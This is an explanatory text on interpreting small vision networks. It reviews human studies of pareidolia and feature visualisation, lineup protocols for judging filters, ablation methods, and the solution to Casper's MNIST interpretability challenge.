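*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Its method uses only the sign of each number in a layer's activations, and groups words whose signs agree. On three language models with random weights, an unsupervised search found 0, 0 and 1 out of 200 features. That one feature grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which have no obvious connection. Of 175 concepts the researchers defined by hand, the random models yielded 0, 0 and 11, while two of the trained models yielded all 175 and the third yielded 168 of 171.

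Nalagatla and colleagues used one random seed, so the smallest possible p-value for any one model is 0.5. The differences between trained and untrained networks are so large that they would probably hold with more seeds, but they apply to this method and not to sparse autoencoders.

The two findings may well be compatible. Heap and colleagues noticed that features from random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while features from trained models responded to more words in later layers. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, and a random network can produce it just by keeping different words apart. Grouping "Paris" with "Rome" is harder because the network has to respond to different words in the same way.

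If this explanation carries over to images, the choice of score matters a lot. An untrained filter can easily respond to one colour or to ink in one place, and a caption describing that pattern may predict its responses to new images well. Responding to closed loops of different sizes, positions and thicknesses should be much harder without training, so a score that requires this ability is more likely to separate a trained digit classifier from its untrained copies.

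## How well people read these pictures, and how to view them blind

Even when a picture from a trained network looks quite unlike anything its untrained copies produce, a viewer can still mislabel it. Experiments from two fields help to judge how likely that is. Psychologists have measured how often people report familiar shapes in noise, and interpretability researchers have measured how well people predict a unit's responses after seeing pictures of it.

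### Faces and letters in noise

Pareidolia is seeing a familiar thing in a pattern that doesn't contain it. Gosselin and Schyns (2003) studied it in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*. In one experiment, observers who looked at white noise firmly believed they saw the letter S, and in another they believed they saw a smile on a face. The researchers then inferred the shape the observers had in mind with the same kind of averaging that produces classification images. Because the noise contained no S, an S in the average of the chosen images comes from the observer's memory.

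Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, tested 699 students on 480 noise images made of dark blobs in random places. The students began with 40 trials in which half of the images contained an easily visible face or letter, followed by 40 with fainter ones and 40 with noise alone. Nobody told them that the targets had gone. They then judged the 480 noise images, each shown for at most 0.6 seconds. They reported a face in 32 per cent of the images in the first experiment and a letter in 36 per cent in the second. In the third, where every image had an oval outline, they reported a face in 36 per cent. The vast majority said afterwards that they were convinced some of the images had contained targets.

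Without the oval, students tended to report a face when dark patches were scattered around the image, especially on the left. With it, the dark patches associated with a report formed a pattern of eyes, nose and mouth. An empty outline was enough to make people look for features in particular places. A caption, or a clear edge filter next to an unclear one, might have a similar effect on someone looking at a page of filters, though the experiment didn't test this.

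Liu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing Jesus in toast*, found similar rates. They told participants that half of the noise images contained a face or a letter, and the participants reported faces in 34 per cent and letters in 38 per cent. The study was small, with 25 participants according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast* and 20 according to CBS News.

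Rieth and colleagues encouraged students to answer yes about half the time, and Liu and colleagues led participants to expect a target in half the images. Participants who saw nothing may sometimes have said yes just to comply, so these rates don't show that people see faces in a third of all noise.

Compliance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In *Network mechanisms of ongoing brain activity's influence on conscious visual perception*, participants claimed to recognise something in 28 per cent of scrambled photographs. Scrambling had removed all meaningful content but kept some simple image statistics that differ between categories, such as animals. Participants named the original photograph's category correctly 61.7 per cent of the time when they claimed to recognise something, and 27.7 per cent when they didn't. Careless button presses wouldn't produce this difference. People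 seem to have picked up real but meaningless cues and experienced them as an object.

The experiment closest to reading first-layer filters used gratings, which are patches of parallel stripes. Haarsma, Deveci and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers*, showed 25 people a faint grating in noise on half of the trials and noise alone on the other half. They chose noise patches with very little striped structure in any direction. Participants reported which way the stripes ran and how sure they were of having seen any, with the option of saying they had seen none. On 36 per cent of the noise-only trials, they reported a grating with high confidence. They had good reason to expect one, because every practice trial the day before had contained a grating. People who look at first-layer filters also expect stripes, because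 textbooks show so many striped filters.

### Agreement between viewers

It is tempting to trust a reading if several people agree on it. But *A machine learning approach to predict perceptual decisions* shows an image of pure noise that six out of seven participants classified as a face. The study used 402 such images, and simple arithmetic suggests that one like this isn't surprising. Suppose each person calls a third of the images faces, independently of the others. The probability that at least six of the seven agree on a given image is

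7 × (1/3)⁶ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁷ = 15/2187, or about 0.007

With 402 images, this would happen nearly three times by luck alone. It should happen more often if some images contain two dark blobs above a third. The viewers would then be agreeing about something real in the picture, even though the blobs were an accident of the noise.

Viewers also differ from one another. In *No common factor for illusory percepts*, Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023) showed 82 adults the noise images from the *Seeing Jesus in toast* study. In the hardest part, they didn't say how many of the images contained a face. People who were more prone to pareidolia also tended to report more delusional ideas in everyday life. So the number of edges someone finds on a page of filters depends partly on the viewer.

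The way people look also matters. Laflamme and Enns (2019), in *Superstitious Perception*, asked people to detect an assigned target in white noise, telling some to search actively and others to let the image come to them. The passive group made more false reports when the noise happened to resemble the target. The active group showed no such correlation, which suggests that they were answering from memory. Someone who has spent an afternoon trying to work out what a filter detects is searching actively, so a newcomer's relaxed first impression may be more informative.

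The rate of about one in three doesn't carry over to plotted filters, because most of the noise in these studies appeared only briefly, and you can look at a plotted filter for as long as you like. But small random filters can contain edges by chance. If each weight of a 3×3 filter is equally likely to be positive or negative, the left column is entirely negative and the right column entirely positive with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. The reverse pattern and the two horizontal edges are equally likely, and no filter can match two of these patterns at once, so one random filter in 16 has the signs of a perfect vertical or horizontal edge. A page of 32 random filters contains two of these on average, and has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one.

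For a 5×5 filter to show an edge with two full columns on each side, 20 weights must have the right sign, which happens by chance only about four times in a million. People who see edges in random 5×5 filters must therefore be accepting a looser resemblance. How loose a resemblance they accept varies from viewer to viewer, so it has to be measured.

### Choosing the image that excites a unit

The best-known experiment on pictures of units is by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. It used Inception V1, the network from *Feature Visualization*. In each trial, participants saw reference images for one unit, some that excited it strongly and some that hardly excited it at all. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from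 the bottom, would also excite it strongly. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

In Borowski and colleagues' main experiment, the ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 per cent with natural ones. The natural images were the photographs that activated the unit most and least, and were included only as a baseline. Without any reference images, participants were close to chance. Synthetic images therefore help people predict a unit's responses, but ordinary dataset examples help more.

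A percentage score on a two-way choice overstates how often viewers know the answer, because half of all guesses are right. Suppose viewers know the answer in a share k of the trials and guess in the rest. Their score c is then k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2c − 1. A score of 82 per cent corresponds to knowing the answer in 64 per cent of trials, and a score of 92 per cent to 84 per cent. Real viewers often have a partial idea of the answer, but the conversion still helps when comparing scores.

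A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of pictures. When participants saw only one strongly exciting image per unit, their scores fell to 65 per cent with a synthetic image and 73 per cent with a natural one. By the formula, they knew the answer in 30 and 46 per cent of trials, respectively. Publications often print a single synthetic image per unit, so this result is a good reason to show several, along with images that leave the unit inactive.

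Experts, who knew about convolutional networks or had worked with feature visualisations, did no better than lay people in the second experiment, so a colleague from another department can serve as a viewer for a small classifier. Participants did only slightly better on units hand-picked for their clear pictures than on random ones. The difference wasn't significant, but with ten participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage.

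### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

People often defend synthetic images by arguing that they isolate what causes a unit to respond. In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so you can't tell from top-activating examples which of the two causes the response, but you might be able to tell from a synthetic image. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, again on Inception V1.

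1. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit.
2. They moved a grey or coloured square of 90×90 pixels across it and recorded the unit's activation at each position.
3. They kept two versions, one with the square where it reduced the activation most and one with the square where it reduced it least.
4. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the version that excited it more.

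If people understand what causes the response, they should notice which square hides that cause. The researchers recruited 323 people online and compared five kinds of reference image, showing each participant only one kind. One group saw no reference images.

Participants scored 68 per cent with synthetic images according to the article's abstract (67 in its results section), and 60 per cent with none. They scored 66 to 67 per cent with natural examples, a mixture of natural and synthetic images, or photographs blurred except in the most important place. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so there is no evidence that synthetic images convey causes better than the other kinds of image.

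| Task on Inception V1 | Comparison level | Synthetic images | Natural examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the exciting photograph, set of references | 50% (chance) | 82% | 92% |
| Choose the exciting photograph, one reference | 50% (chance) | 65% | 73% |
| Choose the less harmful square | 60% (no references) | 68% | 66–67% |

The group without references scored 10 points above chance. They may have assumed, for example, that a square over the main object does more harm than one over the sky. People shown synthetic images scored 18 points above chance, so the pictures account for only 8 of those points.

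### What a forced choice leaves out

A forced-choice test measures whether a viewer can tell two images apart, so a viewer can pass it with a wrong description of what the unit detects. For example, a unit in a digit classifier might respond to a closed loop in the lower half of the image. Its strongest images are 6s and 8s, and its weakest are 1s. A viewer who thinks the unit responds to "a lot of ink" will be right every time the choice is between an 8 and a 1. Pairing a 6 with a 9 that has the same amount of ink would expose the mistake, but a test that uses only the unit's strongest and weakest images may never include such a pair.

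Borowski and colleagues chose the extremes to find out how helpful the pictures can be at best. Their results of 82 and 92 per cent are therefore closer to upper limits than to typical values. For a small classifier, a more informative test uses pairs of images from the same digit class, with similar amounts of ink but clearly different responses.

Viewers can also find the answer by elimination, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They used two networks from a 2023 study in which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine vision models on the two-photograph task, with 80 units or features from each, and concluded that more capable models aren't necessarily easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues repeated the task but replaced the strongly exciting reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking. These photographs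 contain little or no information about what excites the unit, so participants should have scored 50 per cent.

Viewers scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them together instead of sliding filters over it. Viewers could still see the images that hardly activated the unit and use them to rule out a candidate. If those images all show corn, the photograph without corn is more likely to be the right answer, whatever the unit detects.

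In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's new baseline and find that the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. As a share of the points available above its baseline, ResNet-50 scored 57.5 per cent (23/40) and ViT-B/32 scored 56.9 per cent (26.4/46.4). The two networks are practically equal by this measure, so the safest conclusion is that the original ranking wasn't reliable.

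### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues gave viewers tasks that had no wrong option to rule out. They studied six vision transformers, two trained to classify ImageNet photographs and four foundation models, which are trained on very large collections for use in many tasks. The units were features from sparse autoencoders. For each feature, viewers saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that excited it, with heatmaps showing where it responded. After quality checks, the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

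In the first task, viewers clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on where the clicked pixel ranks in the photograph's heatmap, from 0 for the coldest pixel to 50 for one with exactly the average heat and 100 for the hottest. For example, suppose 70 per cent of the pixels are colder than average and the viewer clicks on one that is hotter than 85 per cent of all the pixels. That pixel ranks halfway between the average and the hottest, so the click scores 75.

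Random clicks wouldn't usually average 50, which the researchers call the chance level. In the same example, 70 per cent of random clicks would land on the colder side and score 25 on average, and the other 30 per cent would score 75 on average, for an overall average of 40. People also tend to click on the main object rather than at random. A better baseline would be a group that clicks without having seen the feature's pictures, like the group without references in the occlusion experiment.

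In the second task, viewers described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how closely a description matches the parts of the photographs that activated the feature, as measured by CLIP, a network that compares text with images. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

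| Model | Pointing (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four foundation models scored lower than the supervised model of the same size, ViT-B, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The scores did not correlate significantly with how well the models classified or segmented images, but with six models only a very strong correlation would be significant. The scores did correlate strongly with locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is confined to a small part of the image. A feature active in one spot gives the viewer something definite to look at.

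Plausibility scores look low because CLIP gives modest values even to good matches. Unrelated descriptions averaged 0.19 and the highest scores were around 0.35, so the models' scores lie roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the way between the two. To be plausible, a description only has to fit the pictures the viewer has seen. "A lot of ink" fits a row of 8s very well, so it is plausible even though the unit ignores equally heavy 9s.

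### Confidence and accuracy

In the study by Borowski and colleagues, participants were more accurate with natural images and, on the trials they got right, much more likely to say they were very confident. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

Among the six transformers, DINOv2 had the highest average confidence but the lowest scores for pointing and agreement, and the second-lowest for plausibility. Confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. Six models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the DINOv2 result shows that people can feel they understand a model's features when they don't, and the people who saw gratings in noise were also confident.

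Feedback might explain part of the difference. Borowski and colleagues told participants after every trial which photograph was correct, so they could learn how far to trust their impressions. People who caption filters usually get no feedback.

These experiments all used pictures of units in large trained networks, and none asked people to label the filters of a digit classifier or of an untrained copy. The claim that people over-read such filters is therefore an inference. The noise experiments show that people who expect a pattern often report one, and the network experiments show that viewers can be confidently wrong even when the pictures are useful. Since a small classifier is easy to examine, you can measure how much your own viewers over-read its filters.

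### A lineup for filters

Buja and colleagues (2009) and Wickham and colleagues (2010) developed two protocols for judging whether a statistical plot shows more than chance. In a lineup, a viewer tries to pick the plot of the real data from among plots of random data. In the Rorschach protocol, named after the inkblot test, viewers see only random plots, which reveals how much they read into them. Both are easy to adapt to filters. For a lineup:

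1. Choose the filter before looking at any of them, for instance by drawing a number from 1 to 32.
2. Make 19 decoys.
3. Draw all 20 pictures with the same size, colour scale and interpolation.
4. Let a program put the real picture in a random position and save the answer in a file that nobody opens yet.
5. Ask someone who has never seen the network's filters to pick the picture that looks least like the others, and to say why.
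6. Write down the choice and the reason, then open the file.

If the filter is no different from the decoys, the viewer picks it by luck with a probability of 1/20, or 0.05.

The choice of decoys determines what a correct pick means. Decoys taken from an untrained copy of the network differ from the real filter in everything that training has changed, including the size of the weights. If all the pictures share a colour range, the viewer might pick the real filter just because it has more contrast. A stricter decoy contains the real filter's own 25 weights in shuffled order. All 20 pictures then contain the same values, so the viewer can identify the real filter only by how they are arranged. For a colour filter, it's best to move the red, green and blue weights of each position together. Shuffling them separately fills the decoys with random colours, and a mostly grey real filter would stand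 out for its lack of colour.

Shuffling also makes the decoys grainy. If the real filter is smooth, people will pick it for its smoothness, whether or not it looks like an edge. To test whether they see an edge, you can use decoys made by blurring random filters until neighbouring weights are about as similar as in the real one. Many of these decoys will look like blobs or soft edges. If viewers can no longer find the real filter, they were identifying it only by its smoothness.

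For a second-layer unit, the pictures are synthetic images or sets of top-activating crops. The decoys are made from untrained copies of the network with the same program and settings.

### Several viewers and many filters

With five viewers who choose independently, the number of lucky picks follows the binomial distribution. The probability that none of them picks the real filter by luck is 0.95⁵, or 0.774, and the probability that exactly one does is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 0.204. That leaves

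1 − 0.774 − 0.204 ≈ 0.023

for two or more. Two correct picks out of five are therefore already stronger evidence than one out of one. The table shows how many you need to keep the probability of luck at or below 0.05.

| Viewers | Correct picks needed | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.016 |

Viewers' picks may not be independent even if the viewers sit in separate rooms, because they may share the same taste. If five viewers with identical taste see the same 20 pictures, and the real filter is as random as the decoys, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the most striking picture, in which case all five will pick it. The probability of five correct picks is therefore 0.05, the same as for one correct pick from one viewer. Using new decoys for each viewer doesn't solve this, because a random filter that happens to be striking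 will stand out from most sets of decoys.

For a claim about the whole layer, you can give each viewer a different filter with its own decoys. For a claim about one filter, adding decoys may be better than adding viewers. With 99 decoys, the probability of picking the real filter by luck is 0.01 even if all viewers have identical taste, and 100 pictures, each 5×5 squares, still fit on a page.

Testing all 32 filters brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. If every filter were random, 1.6 of them would pass a one-viewer lineup on average. With five independent viewers, requiring three correct picks lowers the probability that a random filter passes to about 0.0012, and the expected number of false passes among 32 filters to 0.04. Viewers will also learn what trained filters look like as they go, especially if they find out which picks were correct, so it's sensible to withhold the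 answers until the end and give each viewer only some of the filters.

### Measuring how much people see in noise

In the Rorschach protocol, viewers first see a full page of 32 random filters and answer the question you would ask about the real ones, such as which are edge detectors. They then see the real page. It is better if half of the viewers see the real page first. Nobody should know which page is which.

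Suppose a viewer marks 14 of the 32 real filters as edge detectors. If the same viewer marks 9 random ones, the difference is only 5, which chance could easily produce with pages of this size. If the viewer marks only 1 random filter, the count of 14 is much more impressive. The count for random filters also shows how loosely the viewer defines an edge, which is hard to find out by asking.

It's useful to check which random filters the viewers mark. If they mostly mark the same ones, they have similar preferences, and a lineup with five viewers will be less informative than the binomial calculation suggests. The instructions can also influence how many filters viewers mark. The rates in the pareidolia experiments came from people who expected a target in about half of the images, so a viewer who hears "about half of these are edge detectors" will probably find that many. It's better to say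 that a page may contain any number of them, including none.

### What a correct pick establishes

When viewers reliably pick out the real filter, it differs visibly from the decoys, but their description of it may still be wrong. For example, the brightness filter described earlier can look just like an edge filter. It would pass a lineup because its orderly columns are easy to spot among shuffled versions. Every viewer might say they chose it because it was the only edge, which would be wrong about what it mostly detects.

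Viewers' reasons for their choices can reveal a fault in the test. If several people say they chose a picture because it was darker or had a strange border, they were responding to a difference in how the pictures were made, and the lineup should be repeated with corrected decoys and new viewers.

A filter that fails a lineup may still have structure. If five viewers each have a 20 per cent chance of noticing a faint pattern, two or more will pick correctly only about a quarter of the time. Some structure, such as the alignment that Maennel and colleagues found between filters and image patches, appears only when you analyse many filters together.

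### Writing labels blind

Once a filter has passed the lineup, several people should label it independently, before they discuss it and without knowing how well the network performs. It's better to choose people who weren't in the lineup, since those who were already know which picture stood out. Mixing in decoys and allowing "no pattern" as an answer shows whether people label noise just as readily.

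Viewers' labels have to agree more often than their labelling habits alone would predict. Suppose two people each call half of all pictures edges, 30 per cent blobs and 20 per cent lines. Even if they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 per cent, of the pictures. If they actually agree on 60 per cent, they are only about a third of the way from chance to full agreement, since (0.60 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) is 0.35. If they agree just as often on the decoys, the labels reflect the viewers' shared taste rather than the effects of training.

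When viewers describe the pictures in their own words, someone has to judge which descriptions match. "Slanted line" and "diagonal stroke" clearly do, but "curve" and "corner" might or might not. The judge should work from the text alone, without seeing the pictures or knowing which labels belong to decoys. Where viewers disagree, the competing labels are worth keeping because they may predict different responses. If one viewer writes "loop" and another writes "a lot of ink", the filter's responses to a thin 0 and a heavy 1 will help to decide between them.

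The labels should then go into a dated file before anyone tests them on new images or changes the network. If "edge" fails and someone replaces it with "thick edge on the left", the new label needs testing on images that weren't used to come up with it.

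## Testing a reading by changing the network

Even a label that predicts a unit's responses to new images doesn't show whether the network uses the unit. Ablation can test this by replacing the unit's activation, or the whole activation map of a convolutional unit, and running the later layers on the modified activations. The result can depend heavily on the replacement value.

### Four replacement values

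- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0, on the assumption that 0 means "nothing detected".
- *Minimum ablation* uses the lowest activation the unit has on any image in the dataset. It assumes that the unit signals a pattern by going up, so that its lowest value means "nothing detected".
- *Mean ablation* uses the unit's average activation. It assumes that later layers treat the average as neutral, even if the unit never takes that value on a real image.
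- *Resampling ablation* uses the unit's activation on another, randomly chosen image. Each value is then one that the unit really produces, but it may not fit the activations of the other units, which still come from the original image.

After a ReLU, zero and minimum ablation are usually the same, because most units output 0 on at least one image. Without a ReLU, they can give opposite results. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 on the 25 per cent of images that contain a pattern and −5 on the rest. The network adds 2 to the activation and answers "class 1" if the total is positive and "class 0" otherwise, so it normally answers "class 1" for exactly the images with the pattern. Zero ablation makes it answer "class 1" for every image, while minimum ablation makes it answer "class 0" for every image.

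| Ablation | New activation | Total | Images with the pattern | Images without it | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | stay in class 1 | move to class 1 | 75% |
| Minimum | −5 | −3 | move to class 0 | stay in class 0 | 25% |
| Mean | −3 | −1 | move to class 0 | stay in class 0 | 25% |
| Resampling | −5 or 3 | −3 or 5 | three quarters move | a quarter move | 37.5% |

The network needs this unit to recognise images that contain the pattern. Zero ablation might lead you to conclude otherwise, because the network gives those images the same answer after the unit's output is set to zero.

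Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information the unit's activation carried about the image, from spoofing, the insertion of false information, as when the value 0 makes an ordinary image look like one with the pattern. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. A random replacement that is independent of the image can't do better, because its expected damage is an average over constants and so can't be lower than the damage from the best one. In the example, the best constant still changes 25 per cent of the answers, while zero ablation changes 75 per cent, so spoofing accounts for the 50-point difference.

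Li and Janson measured these effects in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences that it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, substituting the best constant caused 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as substituting the mean. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the damage from the usual methods.

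In these language-model results, mean ablation did less damage than zero ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found the reverse in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, probably because their networks use ReLU. Later layers often receive a 0 from a ReLU unit, but they seldom receive a map filled with the unit's average at every position. Language-model researchers have not settled on one method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation. Repeating an ablation with a second method takes little time on a small classifier.

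### A network with a secret rule

In 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT divided the MNIST digits into two classes by a secret rule, trained a small convolutional network on the labels, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. He wanted a problem that the people solving it hadn't chosen. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* explains that researchers often test their methods on models and tasks they have picked themselves, which may be unusually easy to interpret.

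The network has two blocks of convolution, ReLU, dropout and pooling. Dropout switches off random units during training. The resulting 400 numbers feed a fully connected layer of 200 neurons, which feeds two outputs. The network correctly labelled 95.58 per cent of the test images. Casper gave two hints about the rule. He revealed that one sentence could describe it, and he supplied a picture of a handwritten 1.

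Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle, and Heimersheim published the solution under the name StefanHex (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. They started at the output, where the answer depends only on the difference between two scores. Each of the 200 neurons changes this difference by its activation times the difference between its two output weights. When they plotted these neurons' activations along the first two principal components, which captured about 90 per cent of the variation, the images formed a V. Images that the network put in class 0 lay at the corner, and those it put in class 1 lay along the two arms. Class 1 therefore seemed to contain two different kinds of image.

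To find out what the kinds were, they used activation maximisation to make synthetic images for the two components, for the directions of the arms and for the score difference. None of these pictures was very clear. They then made one for each of the 200 neurons. Many showed the shape of a 1, and many others showed the same shape with the signs reversed. The neurons with these pictures were also the ones that contributed most to the two components. (In the experiments by Klindt and colleagues described earlier, combinations of units had been easier to interpret than single ones, so it's worth trying both.)

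Next, they ran the hint image through the network, and it landed at the end of one arm. The real image furthest along the other arm was a 0, which didn't help. But when they inverted the hint, replacing each pixel value c by 1 − c to get a black 1 on white, the result matched the direction of the second arm. They concluded that one group of neurons detects the hint's 1, another detects its inverse, and class 0 consists of the images that excite neither group.

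### The rule they found and the true one

By trial and error, they turned this idea into a formula. With x for the pixels of an image and c for those of the hint, the score is

S = Σ xᵢ (cᵢ − 0.5)

Their rule assigns class 0 if S lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and class 1 otherwise. It agreed with the network on 96.2 per cent of the images. S was above this range for about 17,000 images, below it for 14,000 and inside it for 29,000, so always answering class 1 would match the rule on only about 52 per cent of the images.

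Casper's actual rule used the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of two images. He assigned class 1 to images at a small or large distance from the hint, and class 0 to those at a medium distance. This sounds like a different rule, but it is almost the same one. Suppose the hint is purely black and white, so every c is 0 or 1. A pixel adds x to the distance where c is 0, and 1 − x where c is 1. The total distance is

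D = Σ xᵢ + Σ cᵢ − 2 Σ xᵢcᵢ = Σ cᵢ − 2S

The sum of the hint's pixels is constant, so a medium distance corresponds exactly to a medium score. The two rules can differ only because of the grey pixels at the edges of the hint's stroke. The network mislabelled 4.42 per cent of the test images, so even the true rule probably wouldn't match the network's answers much better than 96.2 per cent.

The formula also shows that "1 detector" is an imprecise name. If all pixels were between 0 and 1, S could never be lower than −392, so the images in the formula must have pixel values from 0 to 255. Dividing the limits by 255 gives −68 and −30. For a black-and-white digit, S is then the amount of ink that overlaps the hint minus half of all the ink. A blank image scores 0, which puts it on the same side as the 1s, along with any digit that has fewer than 60 white pixels, whatever its shape. A digit with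 150 white pixels, of which 5 overlap the hint, scores −70 and counts as similar to the inverted 1. As far as the rule describes the two groups, "little ink outside the hint's stroke" and "a lot of ink outside it" would be more accurate captions. The 0 at the end of the second arm fits this reading if it was drawn with thick strokes.

### Zero ablation misleads, minimum ablation works

So far, the evidence that the network used these two groups of neurons was indirect. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first tested this claim with zero ablation, which they expected to work because the neurons seemed to respond only to special patterns. But setting the inverted-1 detectors to zero moved almost all images into class 1. When these detectors find nothing, they contribute a negative amount to the score difference, which normally keeps ordinary images in class 0. Zero ablation removed that contribution,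 as in the first row of the earlier table.

They then replaced each neuron's activation with its minimum over the dataset. This time the results were as predicted. For images more similar to the inverted 1, ablating the 31 inverted-1 detectors reduced performance to 50 per cent, while ablating the 48 detectors for the normal 1 had almost no effect. For images more similar to the 1, it was the other way round. The 50 per cent probably doesn't mean that the network answered at random, since it would also be right about half the time if it put every image in class 0.

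This account conflicts with the published list of layers, which has a ReLU after the 200 neurons. The output of a ReLU can't be negative. If the solvers recorded the activations before the ReLU, changing a negative value to zero should have made no difference, since ReLU turns both into zero. Perhaps the list doesn't match the network they tested. The discrepancy doesn't affect the minimum-ablation results, but it does affect the explanation of why zero ablation failed. Anyone repeating the experiment should check where in the code the replacement happens.

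### Swapping everything the hypothesis allows

Their last test used causal scrubbing. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposes to test an interpretation with resampling ablations that should preserve the model's behaviour if the interpretation is right. In the puzzle, the interpretation divided the 200 neurons into 48 detectors for the 1, 31 for its inverse, and 121 that do nothing useful. For each image, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced all of the activations at once:

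1. The 121 useless neurons received activations from random images.
2. If the image's score was above the band, the 48 detectors for the 1 received activations from an image with a similar score. Otherwise, they received activations from any image whose score was not above the band.
3. The 31 detectors for the inverse followed the same procedure for scores below the band.
4. The network computed its answer from these borrowed activations.

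The network's answer stayed the same for 93 to 94 per cent of the images when the scores in step 2 matched to within 1 per cent, and for fewer when the match was looser. If all 200 neurons had received activations from one random image, about half of the answers would have stayed the same, because the two classes are about equally common. The solvers conclude that their hypothesis does not explain about 6 per cent of the network's behaviour.

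Such a test is stricter when each neuron's borrowed activation comes from a different image. If all 48 detectors take their values from the same image, anything they encode jointly survives the swap, including things that the hypothesis leaves out. A control that divides the neurons at random into groups of 48, 31 and 121 would also help, because it would show how many answers the procedure preserves under a wrong hypothesis.

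### What the puzzle proves

The synthetic images suggested that there were two opposite groups of neurons, and showed which neurons belonged to them. Only the ablations showed whether the network relied on both groups, whether each group mattered only for its own kind of image, and whether the network could work without the other 121 neurons. They also showed that an inactive detector could still affect the network's answer.

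The solvers had more help than someone looking at an unknown classifier would have. Their hint was the image the rule used, so they could compare their pictures with it and place it on the V. Casper later regretted providing it, because one person found the rule by playing with the model, without looking inside. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have solved the puzzle without the hint, which is plausible but impossible to check. He also saw and confirmed their solution before they published it, whereas in most real cases nobody knows the right answer.

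The solvers analysed only the 200 fully connected neurons and the weights that follow them. They never interpreted a convolutional filter or explained how the two convolutional layers produce the input to those neurons. It is therefore possible to recover almost exactly what a small convolutional network computes without interpreting any of its filters. Computing the rule also doesn't obviously require detecting edges, since the rule only adds up weighted pixels. If some of the first-layer filters looked like edge detectors, an account of how they recognise the strokes of digits would have sounded convincing without explaining anything about the two classes.

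Casper calls the result a clear win for this kind of research, but stresses that the puzzle was a toy. Several others who tried his puzzles got stuck. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tried a second puzzle, a small transformer that sorts pairs of numbers into two classes. They explained how the model worked but argued that recovering its labelling rule was not feasible. Casper thinks this network labelled points by interpolating between nearby examples instead of learning a compact procedure, which would mean that a classifier can be accurate without containing a rule for an interpreter to find.

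### Whether units that are easy to name matter more

In the puzzle, the neurons with recognisable pictures were also the ones the network used. People often expect this to be true in general, and concentrate on units they can name. Morcos and colleagues tested the idea with a measure of class selectivity, which compares a unit's average activation m₁ for the class that excites it most with its average activation m₂ for all the other classes together:

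selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

A unit that responds only to 7s has a selectivity of 1, and one that responds equally to all digits has a selectivity of 0. The experiment set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose each time.

In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, which had no filters, a unit's selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage caused by removing it. The convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 had eleven layers with 64 to 512 filters each, far more than the example network. In these, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units also did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues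 warned that studying highly selective units, or searching for the images that excite single units most, may be misleading.

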